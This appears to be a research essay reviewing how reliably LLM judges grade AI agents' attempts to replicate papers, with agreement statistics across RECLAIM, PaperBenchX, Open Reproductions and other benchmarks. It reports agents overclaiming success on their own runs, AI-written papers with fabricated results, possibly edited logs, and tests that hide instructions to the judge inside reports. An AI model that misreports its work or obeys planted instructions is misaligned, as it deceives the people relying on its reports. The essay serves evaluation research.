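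The F1 in this example depends on only the 86 runs that received a pass from anyone. If we treat the runs as a sample of similar ones, its margin of error is about seven points either way. The margin should be somewhat wider in practice, since four runs on the same paper are not independent.

The number of runs in the comparison is also a little unclear. Salunkhe and colleagues report that 25 of the 400 planned runs have no grade from the auditor, although only four never started. That leaves 21 runs that the humans scored and the auditor apparently did not. The researchers count ungraded runs as failures, which would lower the F1 only if the humans passed some of them.

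Each run had only one human grader, so, as with JudgeEval, some of the auditor's apparent errors may be the human's. If one of the three graders was unusually strict, the auditor would look lenient on that person's share of the runs. Salunkhe and colleagues chose a language model partly because it can work through logs and outputs in minutes and so read more of each run than a person can. If so, the graders may sometimes have missed evidence that the auditor found. Salunkhe and colleagues do not say how long the graders spent on a run or whether they knew the papers' subjects.

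The human graders and the auditor may also share some errors. The folder includes the agent's report, which says whether the agent believes it succeeded, so the graders could see the agent's verdict but not the auditor's. A persuasive report could mislead both the graders and the auditor, and their agreement would then look like accuracy. Both would also miss a number that came from a convincingly edited log.

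Agreement about how to apply the rubric does not show that the rubric is right, either. With a 5% tolerance, a replication of SharpZO can miss its target by almost four percentage points and still pass, and that is often more than the improvement a machine learning paper claims. A human who follows the rubric has to accept such a result, as the auditor does. A human grader also cannot tell from the folder why an honest run missed its target. Salunkhe and colleagues count 76 runs that carried out the experiment faithfully but landed outside the tolerance. They did not reproduce the papers themselves, so they cannot separate agents' mistakes from differences in hardware or random seeds.

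They don't report F1 separately for each agent. The auditor passed 27 runs by DeepSeek-V4-Flash but only 10 by MiniMax-M2.7, so per-agent figures would be rough. They could still show whether the auditor was much more lenient toward one agent. Fiedler's results on exam questions show why this is worth checking even when no agent shares a developer with the judge.

### Agents' verdicts on their own runs

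Each agent ends its run by stating whether it reproduced the result. These statements are the cheapest possible grades, and they differ greatly from the auditor's:

| Agent | Claimed reproductions | Confirmed by the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 27 |
| Qwen3.6-27B and Muse Spark 1.2 together | 66 | 36 |
| All four | 128 | 73 |

Accepting the agents' own reports of success would raise the measured success rate from 18% to 32%. It would also put MiniMax-M2.7 far ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, although the auditor ranked DeepSeek-V4-Flash first and MiniMax-M2.7 last.

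The totals understate the disagreement, because confirmed runs are not necessarily the ones that the agents claimed. At most 10 of MiniMax-M2.7's claims, 19 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's and 36 of the other two agents' can have been among the confirmed runs, which makes 65 in all. The auditor must therefore have rejected at least 63 of the 128 claims, or about half. Treated as a judge and compared with the auditor, the agents could reach an F1 of no more than 0.65. The auditor did clearly better than that against the humans. (A direct comparison of the agents' claims with the human scores would be more informative, but Salunkhe and colleagues do not give one.)

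A false claim of success may be an honest mistake. The agent receives the target value but has to work out from the paper the exact configuration that should produce it. It can run the wrong experiment, get a number near the target and mistake the result for a successful replication. For seven of the papers, the released files contain a setting that differs from the one in the paper.

It is harder to explain why the auditor passed at least eight DeepSeek-V4-Flash runs that the agent had not claimed as reproductions. Some of these runs may have lacked a readable verdict, since only 359 runs had one. In others, the agent may have called a result partial because it fell slightly short of the target, while the auditor passed it under the 5% tolerance. The auditor may also have been too lenient. Rechecking these runs would be an easy way to look for wrong passes, because even the agent had not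 claimed that they succeeded.

Salunkhe and colleagues also had a language model read the runs and label the main cause of each failure. It marked one of the 73 confirmed reproductions as having measured the wrong released file. If that label is right, the auditor passed a run that should have failed. Only one such case in 73 is reassuring, but agreement between two language models is weaker evidence than agreement with a person.

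### Why 0.82 and 0.83 are different measurements

Salunkhe and colleagues set their F1 of 0.82 beside JudgeEval's 0.83 "for comparison". Besides the unit they grade and the share of items that pass, the two tests differ in their judges, their material and the way they compute F1:

| | JudgeEval | RECLAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Item graded | One leaf requirement | One whole run |
| Judge | o3-mini, reading a fixed prompt | Claude Sonnet 5, opening files and running scripts |
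| Material | Partial replications of 5 papers, some adapted from the authors' code | Agents' own runs on 100 papers |
| How F1 is computed | Averaged over papers, and probably over passes and fails | On the "reproduced" verdict |
| F1 of a coin flip | 0.49 | About 0.27 |

The last row reflects how rarely agents succeed. If 73 of 396 runs deserve to pass, a judge that flips a coin will be correct on only 18% of the runs it passes, which gives it an F1 of 0.27. A score of 0.82 is then three-quarters of the way from guessing to perfection, while o3-mini's 0.83 is two-thirds of the way from its own, higher guessing baseline.

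The comparison depends just as much on how F1 is averaged. In the example where the humans also pass 73 runs, the auditor agrees with them on 310 fails and has an F1 of 0.96 on fails. Averaging this with its 0.82 on passes gives 0.89. If JudgeEval's figures average over both verdicts, as its scores by requirement type suggest, 0.89 is the figure to compare with 0.83. Overall accuracy in the same example is 93%, against 83% for o3-mini, but most of the auditor's correct verdicts are fails, and many of these are probably easy to recognize.

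To reach a verdict on a whole run, the auditor also has to judge whether the agent ran the right experiment, whether it used the right data, whether the number came from that experiment, and whether any departure from the protocol matters. If the auditor got each of these right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, it would get all four right only 81% of the time. This is a rough illustration, because not every error changes the verdict, but it suggests that the auditor is more reliable on single points than an F1 of 0.82 might imply. JudgeEval's judge makes only the individual judgments, and a fixed formula combines them.

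The auditor used a newer model, had more evidence and tools than o3-mini, and did a different task, so these results don't show that it is the better judge. A fair comparison would need both judges to grade the same attempts.

### Rerunning an attempt before grading it

*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) deals with editable logs by rerunning the agent's code. When an agent finishes, the benchmark deletes its generated outputs, restores the submitted code in a fresh environment and runs it without network access. Only files that this second run creates count as evidence. The benchmark has 93 tasks, each based on a published paper, and most are in fields outside machine learning, such as antenna design, photonics and computational chemistry.

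PaperBench also reruns submissions on a clean machine, though Wu and colleagues' table of earlier benchmarks lists it as having no replay-based verification. Unlike PaperBench, their benchmark uses programs to check whatever can be tested directly, such as file formats, units and numerical tolerances. GPT-5.6-sol judges the requirements that need scientific interpretation. It can consult logs and results from an expert's working version of the experiment, whereas PaperBench's judge has the paper but no worked solution.

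For every task, a specialist wrote the rubric and ran a reference solution, then the team scored successful, partly successful and invalid attempts to see whether the grades made sense. Two other experts reviewed the result. Wu and colleagues also ran tests that JudgeEval lacks. They deliberately damaged valid submissions, for example by removing part of a simulator's log or copying one variant's output into another, and checked whether only the affected requirements lost credit. In some test cases, they hid instructions to the judge inside a report or log.

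These checks don't measure the judge's accuracy. When a test revealed a fault in the rubric or the evaluator, the team fixed it and tested again, so every task in the benchmark had passed its own tests before release. This is good engineering, but it doesn't show how often GPT-5.6-sol would disagree with an expert about a new submission by a real agent, and Wu and colleagues don't report that rate.

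Wu and colleagues would have good reason to measure self-preference, because even a mild one could account for the gap of less than one point between the top two agents. GPT-6-Astra averaged 59.08%, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 averaged 58.17%. The judge, GPT-5.6-sol, comes from the same developer as GPT-6-Astra and was also one of the ten competing configurations. The program-run checks limit how much the judge can affect the scores, but Wu and colleagues do not say what share of the 3,168 requirements those checks decide.

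Replay can establish where a number came from, but a grader still has to decide what the number means. One agent's simulations of an optical coupler reran without trouble but produced the wrong physics. The agent received full marks for running them but only 41.9% for validating the paper's claim.

### Human review in the Open Reproductions challenge

The largest test of automated grading so far was Hugging Face's public Open Reproductions challenge, which ran from July 15 to August 2, 2026. A summary of organizer Abid's post, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (2026), reports that 1,221 participants used coding agents to produce 6,816 logbooks covering 2,226 papers from ICML, another large machine learning conference. The automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. It considered every claim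 reproduced in 266 papers.

The judge gave a verdict on each claim. Under the rules Hugging Face (2026) published, a full reproduction or a full falsification earned two points, a small-scale "toy" reproduction earned one, and anything else earned none. Salunkhe and colleagues report that the organizers told the judge not to rely on a logbook's assessment of itself and rechecked every claimed falsification. The organizers also reviewed the leading entries by hand before awarding prizes. Participants competed for $4,000 in computing credits, and Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) describes the leaderboard as only a starting point for choosing the winners.

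Abid reports that some of the claimed falsifications were wrong. Others held up, including ones that identified a flawed theorem about robustness and a loss function that differed between a paper's theory and its code, and some authors began to make corrections. The summary does not include the number of falsifications that failed the review, so an error rate cannot be calculated from it.

The review also covered the two kinds of verdict unequally. The organizers had a good chance of catching a falsification that the judge wrongly accepted, but they would probably have noticed a wrongly accepted reproduction only when its logbook was in the running for a prize. It is reasonable to check falsifications first, since a wrong one can harm a paper's authors. But in replication grading the more worrying error is accepting a reproduction too easily, and a review of falsifications cannot measure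 it.

Different teams often worked on the same paper, and 242 papers ended up with conflicting results. A forum user replying to a post by ProCreations rebuilt the rankings from the public files and found 405 claims, across 240 papers, that had both a "verified" and a "falsified" verdict. The same model, GLM-5.2, had judged every logbook. This unofficial count of papers closely matches Abid's total of 242.

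In one example the user gives, a mathematical result was supposed to hold for a range of values that included the endpoint, 2/3. One team tested the endpoint and found that the result failed there. Another team tested four values inside the range and saw a failure at 0.66, close to the endpoint, which it attributed to slow convergence. The judge accepted the first logbook as a falsification and the second as a verification. The user does not consider this an error by the judge, because it graded each logbook on the evidence it contained.

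I would expect many experts to be less forgiving.

The second logbook tested only a few points inside the range, and the test nearest the disputed endpoint failed. These tests can't confirm a claim about the whole range, so "inconclusive" seems a better verdict. If so, the judge was too lenient here, and the 405 conflicting claims would be a good place to look for more such cases. We can't assume all 405 are errors, because two honest teams can collect different evidence about the same claim.

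The leaderboard is another reason for humans to check the "verified" verdicts. By the same user's figures, the judge awarded full points for about 99% of the first-placed participant's claims and 97% of the runner-up's. Each had more than 350 logbooks in a challenge that lasted 19 days. In RECLAIM, agents reproduced 18% of their targets. The tasks differ a great deal, since challenge participants could choose their papers and many claims needed little computation. The high success rates could reflect two very good participants or a lenient judge, and the published results are not enough to tell which.

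### Human checks on code and written papers

Other studies compare model and human judgments of only part of a replication, or of the paper that an agent writes about its work. *Paper2Code* (2025) introduces PaperCoder, a system that turns a machine learning paper into a code repository by planning, analyzing each file, and then generating the code. PaperCoder outperformed rival systems in both model-based and human evaluations. On average, 0.81% of its lines needed minor fixes before the code would run.

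The agreement between the two kinds of evaluation is useful for someone who only wants to know which system is better, but it is weaker evidence about the scores themselves. A judge that gave every repository ten points too many would still identify the best system, and even a poor judge can do so when that system is much better than the others. The evaluations also concern code, and code that runs after a few repairs may still fail to produce the paper's results.

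The clearest evidence of leniency comes from judges that grade an agent's written account. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schmidgall and colleagues in which language models gave AI-generated papers an average of 6.1 out of 10 and human reviewers gave the same papers 3.8. They also cite MLReplicate, by Gaddipati and colleagues (2026), in which an automated reviewer accepted 10 of 45 papers written by autonomous research systems. In 59% of the human reviews of those 10 papers, the reviewer found fabricated or unsupported claims.

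These judges read finished papers, whereas RECLAIM's auditor reads logs and can recompute results, so their leniency is not direct evidence that the auditor is lenient. It does support the decision to grade the evidence instead of the report, because a well-written paper can describe an experiment that never ran, and a reviewer who sees only the paper is unlikely to notice.

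## How far experts agree with each other

Neither JudgeEval nor RECLAIM reports how often two experts agree, and a judge's agreement with one expert means little without that figure.

Suppose two experts each grade 90% of requirements correctly and make their mistakes independently. They will both be right on 81% of requirements and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. A judge that is also right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, is exactly as accurate as the experts, yet it will agree with each of them on only 82% of requirements. Now suppose the experts are right 99% of the time, and so agree with each other on 98%. A judge that still agrees with each of them on only 82% must grade about 17% of requirements incorrectly, compared with 1% for each expert.

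Neither study provides a way to distinguish these two situations. PaperBench's rubrics probably make it easier for experts to agree, since two research engineers drafted each one and one of the replicated paper's authors checked it, but Starace and colleagues don't report testing this.

### Experts ranking replications of the same figure

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing the missing measurement. Its agents had limited time to reproduce one figure from a well-known paper, working from a copy with that figure removed. To check their judge, the researchers collected 76 rankings from 19 people who had a PhD or were working towards one. Each ranking ordered six attempts at the same figure from best to worst. The experts could see the original figure, the agent's code and a record of its work.

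Falck and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Tau was 0.30 between two experts and 0.19 between an expert and the judge. If there are no ties, this means that two experts put about 65% of the 15 pairs that six attempts make in the same order, and an expert and the judge about 60%. Random ordering would give 50%.

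The judge agreed with experts at 0.19, which looks somewhat worse than the 0.30 between two experts. Without that comparison, 0.19 would make the judge look almost useless. But matching a second expert is a weak test, because when experts agree this little, one person's ranking is too noisy to show much about any judge. Two runs of the judge agreed with each other at 0.66, so the judge was far more consistent than the experts were, though it could still be making the same mistakes each time.

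The experts' agreement of 0.30 is probably lower than it would be on ordinary tasks. Falck and colleagues picked ten tasks on which their judge and a simpler one disagreed strongly, and these may be hard for people to rank as well. The experts also had no rubric and were told to use their own judgment of what a faithful replication looks like, which leaves much more room for disagreement than a PaperBench leaf requirement does.

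### Specific requirements and broad opinions

Experts can agree closely when they check something specific. *DRBench Pro* (2026) tests agents that write long research reports, and its requirements are particular pieces of knowledge that a report should contain. Ten PhD-level annotators graded 3,695 such items as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, with two working independently on each. Their kappa was 0.84, close to the 0.81 that Peng and colleagues found for pass-or-fail requirements on reports and coding records.

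Experts agree much less about the merits of an argument. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed individual comments from human and AI reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. Pairs of experts agreed 86% of the time on whether a comment was correct. But because they considered most comments correct, about 80% of their verdicts would have matched by chance, and kappa was only 0.28. They agreed only 60% of the time on how significant a comment was, with a kappa of 0.31.

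Kappa tends to be low when nearly every item gets the same grade, which is a reason not to read too much into the 0.28. The same problem would arise with replication attempts, because most of them fail. But the raw percentage of agreement can be misleading too. In *BIABench* (2026), which tests agents on the analysis of microscope images, a judge and a cell biologist agreed on 97% of the 221 most critical requirements. The biologist had failed only 8 of them, and the judge also failed 4 of those 8.

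PaperBench's leaf requirements are mostly specific, so two experts might well agree on them about as often as the annotators in *DRBench Pro* did. RECLAIM's graders also had to decide whether a departure from the protocol mattered, and I expect less agreement there.

### Why similar gaps do not prove equal quality

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared a judge's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other. The agents did open-ended research rather than replication. They received a topic from a machine learning workshop, came up with an idea, ran experiments and wrote a paper. Ten people who had reviewed for major conferences graded the papers. Two of them scored each paper from 1 to 10 on clarity, novelty, soundness, significance and overall quality. The judge, which averages the scores of two language models, used the same criteria.

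Chen and colleagues measured the gap between the two reviewers' scores for each paper, and the gaps between the judge's score and the reviewers'. They compared the two sets with a Mann-Whitney test, which sorts all the gaps by size and checks whether those from one set tend to be larger. They found no significant difference on any of the five criteria and concluded that the judge agrees with reviewers about as well as reviewers agree with each other.

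The conclusion may be true, but the test doesn't establish it. A test can fail to find a difference because there is none, or because there is too little data to detect it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two reviewers and the judge grade each of 30 papers. This gives 30 gaps in score between the two reviewers and 60 between the judge and a reviewer. If the gaps between reviewers average 1.5 points and those between the judge and a reviewer average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1.2, the test will miss the difference slightly more than half the time.

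An equivalence test would give better evidence. The researchers would decide in advance how much larger the judge's gaps could be before they mattered, perhaps a quarter of a point, and then check whether the data rule out anything bigger. A study that is too small could not then show that the judge is as good as a reviewer, whereas the method Chen and colleagues used makes that conclusion easier to reach when the study is small.

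Even an equivalence test on these gaps could favour a bad judge, such as one that gives every paper the average score without reading it. The gap between two reviewers reflects both people's quirks, while the gap between this judge and a reviewer reflects only one person's. If the reviewers' scores correlate at less than 0.5, this judge will typically be closer to each reviewer than they are to each other. To rule this out, a study also has to show that the judge's scores rise and fall with the reviewers'.

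The size of the gap between the judge's scores and the experts' also doesn't show whose scores are more accurate. The judge's soundness scores averaged 3.73 and the reviewers' averaged 4.42. The reviewers had the code but mostly read the papers, whereas the judge also inspected the code and logs and caught more fabricated results. The judge's lower scores may therefore be the more accurate ones.

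### A newer model that agreed less with people

*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on a task closer to PaperBench's, but in the social and behavioral sciences. The agent has to replicate a published claim on new data. It extracts the key facts about the original study, plans and runs an analysis, and decides whether the claim holds up. GPT-4o grades most of this work in small steps called checkpoints.

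For the extracted facts, four people scored 53 of the agents' answers against answers written by experts. GPT-4o's scores had a high rank correlation, 0.86, with those four people's scores. ROUGE-L, a simple measure of how many words two texts share in the same order, also reached 0.75, so the scoring was fairly easy.

The other stages were harder to grade. Three people scored each of 128 checkpoints, and their agreement was 0.59 by Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works with more than two graders. GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.659 with the human scores.

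The agreement between the three people helps to show how good 0.659 is. If Nguyen and colleagues averaged the three people's scores, a fourth person of the same reliability would correlate with that average at about 0.69. GPT-4o was therefore nearly as good as one more human grader. (This is a rough estimate, since alpha is not exactly a correlation.)

Scores from GPT-5, a newer model, correlated with the people's at only 0.525 and with GPT-4o's at 0.403. The three correlations give some evidence against the possibility that GPT-5 is the better judge and noticed problems that the people missed. If each set of scores reflects the true quality of the work plus its own independent errors, the correlation between any two sets is the product of their correlations with the true quality. Solving for the correlations with true quality gives 0.93 for the people together, 0.71 for GPT-4o and 0.57 for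 GPT-5, which would make GPT-5 the weakest judge.

This reasoning fails if GPT-4o and the people made the same mistakes. For example, they might all have given credit to plans that sounded sensible but would not have worked. If GPT-5 caught those faults, it would be more accurate but agree less with both. To find out, someone would have to review the checkpoints where GPT-5 disagreed with the people and work out who was right.

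The difference could also be partly due to chance. A standard test for comparing two correlations measured on the same items gives a p-value of about 0.06, and the evidence is weaker if several checkpoints came from the same run. GPT-5 gave every agent a lower average score than GPT-4o did at every stage, but this strictness doesn't explain the result, because subtracting the same number of points from every score leaves a correlation unchanged.

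Nguyen and colleagues kept GPT-4o as their main judge, which seems reasonable. Anyone who replaces PaperBench's o3-mini with a newer model should likewise check the new model against human labels first, because a model that is better at research does not necessarily grade more like an expert.

Experts also disagreed about what the right answers were. Three trained annotators each extracted the key facts from every paper, and GPT-4o scored each person's answers against those of the other two. The annotators averaged 71 out of 100. The best agent, GPT-5, scored 64, which is 36 points below a perfect score but only 7 below the annotators' average.

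### Original authors judging follow-up papers

An author of the original paper is in some ways the ideal grader. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had such authors assess agents' work in *Into the Unknown*. The agents wrote follow-up papers, which is harder than replication because nobody knows the answer in advance. One author from each of 15 papers, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed a follow-up and said what it would have to achieve. The team turned those conditions into a rubric, which the scientists edited.

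Each author then read three AI-written follow-ups without knowing which agent had written them. Lee and colleagues split the authors' comments into individual criticisms. They checked whether any rubric item covered each criticism, and if so, whether the judge, GPT-6-Astra, had reached the same verdict as the author. Converted from percentages to counts, the results are:

| Question to the author | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Judge agreed |
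|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper meet the goal? | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 125 | 104 |
| Is it close to your own paper in quality and impact? | 73 | 55 | 35 |

The judge did best on the question the rubric was written to answer. The rubric and judge together captured fewer than half of the authors' criticisms about overall quality. Lee and colleagues accept this limit and recommend leaving judgments of scientific merit to experts.

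The perfect score on the first question is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the judge rated all 135 papers in the benchmark as falling short of their rubrics. If the authors' criticisms were all complaints, a judge that failed every paper without reading it would have got the same score. The comparison measures how many of the experts' complaints the judge also made, but not how often it faulted something an expert would have accepted. To tell whether a judge is too harsh when it scores replications, we would need to measure that too.

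Only one author assessed each set of papers, so the study doesn't measure agreement between experts. The author also helped set the standard in the rubric. Another scientist in the same field might have wanted something else from the follow-up and so agreed less with the judge.

A rubric's wording can cause disagreement between an expert and a judge. In one case, a materials scientist complained that a paper summarized earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. One rubric item covered whether published literature supported the method's motivation, and another covered how substantively the paper engaged with that literature. The judge gave good marks on both because the paper compared its method with several earlier ones. The scientist didn't dispute that the comparisons were there, but wanted the paper to use them to explain why the method took the form it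 did.

### Vague requirements and grading mistakes

Two graders can disagree because one made a mistake or because the requirement can be read in more than one way. RECLAIM's list of targets can illustrate both.

Under the 5% tolerance that Salunkhe and colleagues use, the lowest passing accuracy for SharpZO is about 75.4%. Consider a hypothetical agent that reaches 75.0%. One grader passes the run after reading 5% as five percentage points, which would put the limit at 74.4%. A second grader correctly reads it as 5% of the target and fails the run. The first grader is wrong, and would probably admit it on rereading the rule.

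RECLAIM's entry for another paper gives "negligible bias", where most entries give a number. The published list cuts the entry short, so the full version may be more precise. If it isn't, graders can't apply the 5% rule, because "negligible" isn't a number. One grader might accept a bias of 0.02 and another might require 0.001 without either having misread anything, and they could still disagree after looking at the evidence together.

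Extra graders help catch mistakes, because two people seldom make the same one and a third can settle a disagreement. They help much less when a requirement is vague, because a majority vote then only shows which reading is more popular. A judge that disagrees with the majority on such a requirement hasn't necessarily made an error, although a validation will count it as one. Rewriting the requirement to make it clear is the way to fix this.

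*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports the most extreme example of this kind. Experts graded answers to business problems using rubrics they had written themselves, and the scores for one case ranged from 0% to 100%. Across the study, two experts' scores were within ten points of each other 47% of the time, compared with 40% for an expert and the automated grader. The grader was nearly as close to the experts as they were to each other, but mainly because the experts disagreed so much.

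A validation can keep track of the two causes by letting graders decline to answer. Peng and colleagues told their annotators to flag ambiguous requirements instead of guessing. The biologist in *BIABench* could skip any item they couldn't settle from the files, and skipped 188 of 1,273 (15%). If the biologist had been forced to answer those items, the gold labels would have included guesses, and the judge would have been scored on whether it matched them.

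JudgeEval and RECLAIM could both add a check of this kind without regrading everything. A second expert grading one PaperBench submission of average size would produce about 400 pairs of labels. The two experts could then discuss their disagreements and sort them by whether they came from a slip or an unclear requirement. For RECLAIM, the best place to start would be the runs that the auditor scored 7 or 8.

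## Grading the same attempt with different judges

Researchers can measure how much a judge's design affects scores without collecting human labels. They grade a set of submissions, change one part of the judge, such as its model, its tools or the wording of its rubric, and grade the same submissions again. Any difference in the scores comes from the change to the judge, or from chance if the judge's grades vary from run to run.

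This design can't show which judge is right. Suppose two judges grade 100 pass-or-fail requirements and disagree on 30. On each of those 30, one judge must be wrong, so the worse judge has made at least 15 mistakes, but the grades don't show which judge that is. Both judges could also be wrong on some of the 70 requirements where they agree.

Few of these experiments use replication attempts. Starace and colleagues ran SimpleJudge with five models on the same replications, and Nguyen and colleagues compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 on social science replications. Both teams had human labels for comparison. Most of the other experiments use AI-written papers, spreadsheets, coding tasks or short texts, so their effects may differ in size for replication attempts.

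### Changing the model

Results varied most between judges in *AI-Researcher* (2025), which describes a system that carries out research and writes papers about it. The developers had five models compare 22 of the system's papers with human-written papers on the same subjects. Each model rated the AI's paper from −3 (significantly inferior) to 3 (significantly superior), and a rating of −1 or higher counted as "comparable". The developers also tested most of the judges on 32 pairs of human-written conference submissions, each with one accepted and one rejected paper.

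| Judge | AI papers rated comparable | Average rating of AI papers | Accepted paper preferred | Average rating of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18 of 22 | −0.53 | 26 of 32 | 0.31 |
| o1-mini | 12 of 22 | −1.09 | – | – |
| o3-mini | 3 of 22 | −1.51 | 29 of 32 | 0.70 |
| Claude 3.5 | 3 of 22 | −1.58 | 29 of 32 | 0.99 |
| Claude 3.7 | 5 of 22 | −1.70 | 26 of 32 | 0.69 |

The share of the 22 papers judged comparable ranges from 14% to 82%, depending on the judge. GPT-4o and o3-mini must have disagreed on at least 15 papers, so at least one of these judges was wrong about eight or more.

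The cut-off makes the judges look further apart than they are. Their average ratings differ by only 1.2 points on a scale that spans six points, but the averages fall on either side of the −1 cut-off, so the verdicts differ greatly. The same effect could occur in RECLAIM's results, because most of its reproductions scored exactly 8, the lowest passing score.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 were equally good at picking the accepted paper, but one rated 18 of the AI's papers comparable and the other rated 5. A judge can therefore be good at telling which of two papers is better and still set the passing threshold too high or too low.

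GPT-4o seems to give mild ratings to all papers, so it may not be especially generous to AI-written ones. Its average ratings of AI-written papers and of accepted papers are both about a third as far from zero as Claude 3.5's. A fixed cut-off passes papers that GPT-4o criticizes only mildly. If its ratings are mild for all papers, each judge needs its own cut-off, set using human labels.

Changing the model had a much smaller effect in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026). Their benchmark, MBABench-2.0, asks agents to build financial models from scratch. Programs check 20 of its 129 criteria, and a judge based on GPT-5.6 Sol grades the rest by inspecting the workbook. The team regraded 303 attempts by three agents with a stronger and more expensive model, Fable 5.1. The two sets of scores correlated at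 0.90, and the agents stayed in the same order. Fable's scores averaged 1.91 points lower out of 100.

These scores were probably stable because each one combines more than a hundred specific checks, so a few changed verdicts barely change the score. Two of the agents were also more than 11 points apart, so they were unlikely to swap ranks.

Judges agree less when they score papers as a whole. In *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) had Gemini, Claude and GPT-5.4 score 75 papers from five AI research systems for originality, rigor, clarity and significance. Gemini and Claude gave one system more than twice the score of the next best. GPT-5.4's scores correlated only weakly with theirs (about 0.32), and the researchers suggest that it applies different criteria. Human scores would be needed to tell whether GPT-5.4 is the best or the worst of the three judges.

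### Whether judges are lenient or harsh

Changing the model can show that one judge is stricter than another, but we need an outside standard to tell whether either is too strict. *Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall and colleagues, 2025), which Salunkhe and colleagues cite, used reviews by ten PhD students as that standard. The students reviewed 15 papers that the Agent Laboratory system had written on its own. The automated reviewer scored these papers 2.3 points higher on average than the students did. Its average score was slightly above that of accepted NeurIPS papers (about 5.9 out of 10).

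The automated reviewer and the students also ranked the three models behind the papers in opposite orders:

| Model behind the papers | Automated reviewer | Students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.2 | 3.5 |
| o1-mini | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| o1-preview | 5.9 | 4.0 |

With only five papers per model and small differences, neither ranking is reliable. Still, subtracting 2.3 points from every automated score would not have reproduced the students' ranking.

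In an earlier validation on 500 conference submissions, this kind of reviewer's accept-or-reject decisions were 65% accurate, compared with 66% for human reviewers. A newer reviewer in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reached a balanced accuracy of 69% on conference submissions, against 66% for people. But those were ordinary submissions, presumably written mostly by people. Agent Laboratory's papers differ because the system uses scores from an automated reviewer while it revises a paper, which favours changes that raise those scores, whether or not they improve the research.

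Other judges have been harsher than people. *AISSISTANT* (2025) describes a system in which people and AI write papers together, and GPT-5 was more critical of those papers than the human reviewers were. *AISSISTANT* suggests this may be because older models, o1 and GPT-4o-mini, had helped write them. The judge in *MLR-Bench* also gave lower marks for soundness than the human reviewers did.

Poeltl and colleagues provide the most detailed figures. Experts graded 12 spreadsheet attempts, which produced 1,152 verdicts to compare with the Sol judge's. The judge passed 11.1% of the criteria that the experts found violated and failed 1.8% of those they found satisfied. Its overall accuracy of 96.4% implies that the experts found about 220 violations, so the judge made roughly 25 wrong passes and 17 wrong fails. These errors nearly cancel because the attempts satisfied far more criteria than they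 violated, leaving a net excess of about eight passes. The same two error rates would inflate scores much more where most items fail, as on PaperBench's Result Match leaves.

Fable 5.1's stricter grades move in the experts' direction but may go too far, as the experts' labels were compared only with Sol's verdicts. Stronger models have often been stricter judges. Experts working with Poeltl and colleagues to choose a judge noticed that stronger candidates flagged more violations, and in *ReplicatorBench* GPT-5 gave lower scores than GPT-4o at every stage. Replacing PaperBench's o3-mini with a current model might therefore lower agents' scores even if their work were no worse. The lower scores would not necessarily be more accurate, since GPT-5 also agreed with people less than GPT-4o did.

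### Whether judges favour their own family

MBABench-2.0 is a good test of favouritism because one judge is from OpenAI and the other from Anthropic, and two of the agents use models from those same developers. When OpenAI's Sol graded, the agent using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the one using Anthropic's Fable 5.1 by 11.28 points. If each judge favoured its own developer's agent, the lead should have been smaller when Fable graded. It was slightly larger, at 11.58 points, and the change of 0.30 was well within its margin of error of 0.65.

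*AI-Researcher* gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. For seven research problems, the developers ran the system once with GPT-4o and once with Claude 3.5. The two Claude judges rated the Claude-based papers higher by 0.25 and 0.14 points, but OpenAI's o3-mini also rated them higher, by 0.18. GPT-4o's lenient ratings in the main experiment are harder to interpret because GPT-4o writes the manuscripts in the system's standard setup. It may have favored its own writing, though it rated papers written by people just as leniently.

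These comparisons can detect only a preference that differs between the judges. If Sol and Fable both overrated the same agent by two points, the gap between the agents' scores would be wrong by the same amount under both judges. Pombal and colleagues avoided this problem by using requirements that a program could check. The strong bias they found in GPT-5 doesn't contradict the results from MBABench-2.0, since most of their other judges were much less biased.

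### Giving the judge tools

An agentic judge can open files and run commands, while a plain judge reads only its prompt. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on web searches, file and database tasks, and office documents. For all but the web searches, the agentic judge could inspect a recreation of the state in which the agent had left the computer. Giving the judge tools raised F1 from 0.59 to 0.72 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.64 to 0.77 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

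Tools helped more when the record of the agent's actions left more out. On PowerPoint tasks, where a list of clicks gives a poor idea of the finished slide, they added 31 points for GPT-5-mini and 25 for DeepSeek-V3.2. On database tasks, where the list of commands already shows much of what happened, they added only 2 and 6 points.

The PowerPoint results also suggest that the plain judge was too harsh, possibly because it couldn't see the slides and failed good work for lack of proof. The benchmark has two attempts for each of these tasks. If one succeeded and the other failed for each task, plain GPT-5-mini's F1 of 0.45 means it passed at most 58% of the successful attempts, and its F1 of 0.76 with tools means it passed at least 62%.

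Longer reasoning helped less reliably. GPT-5-mini scored 0.72, 0.76 and 0.74 at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did no better with its thinking mode on. Allowing more rounds of tool use helped, especially when the initial limit was low. Strong models also did well without tools. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.75, about the same as GPT-5-mini with tools.

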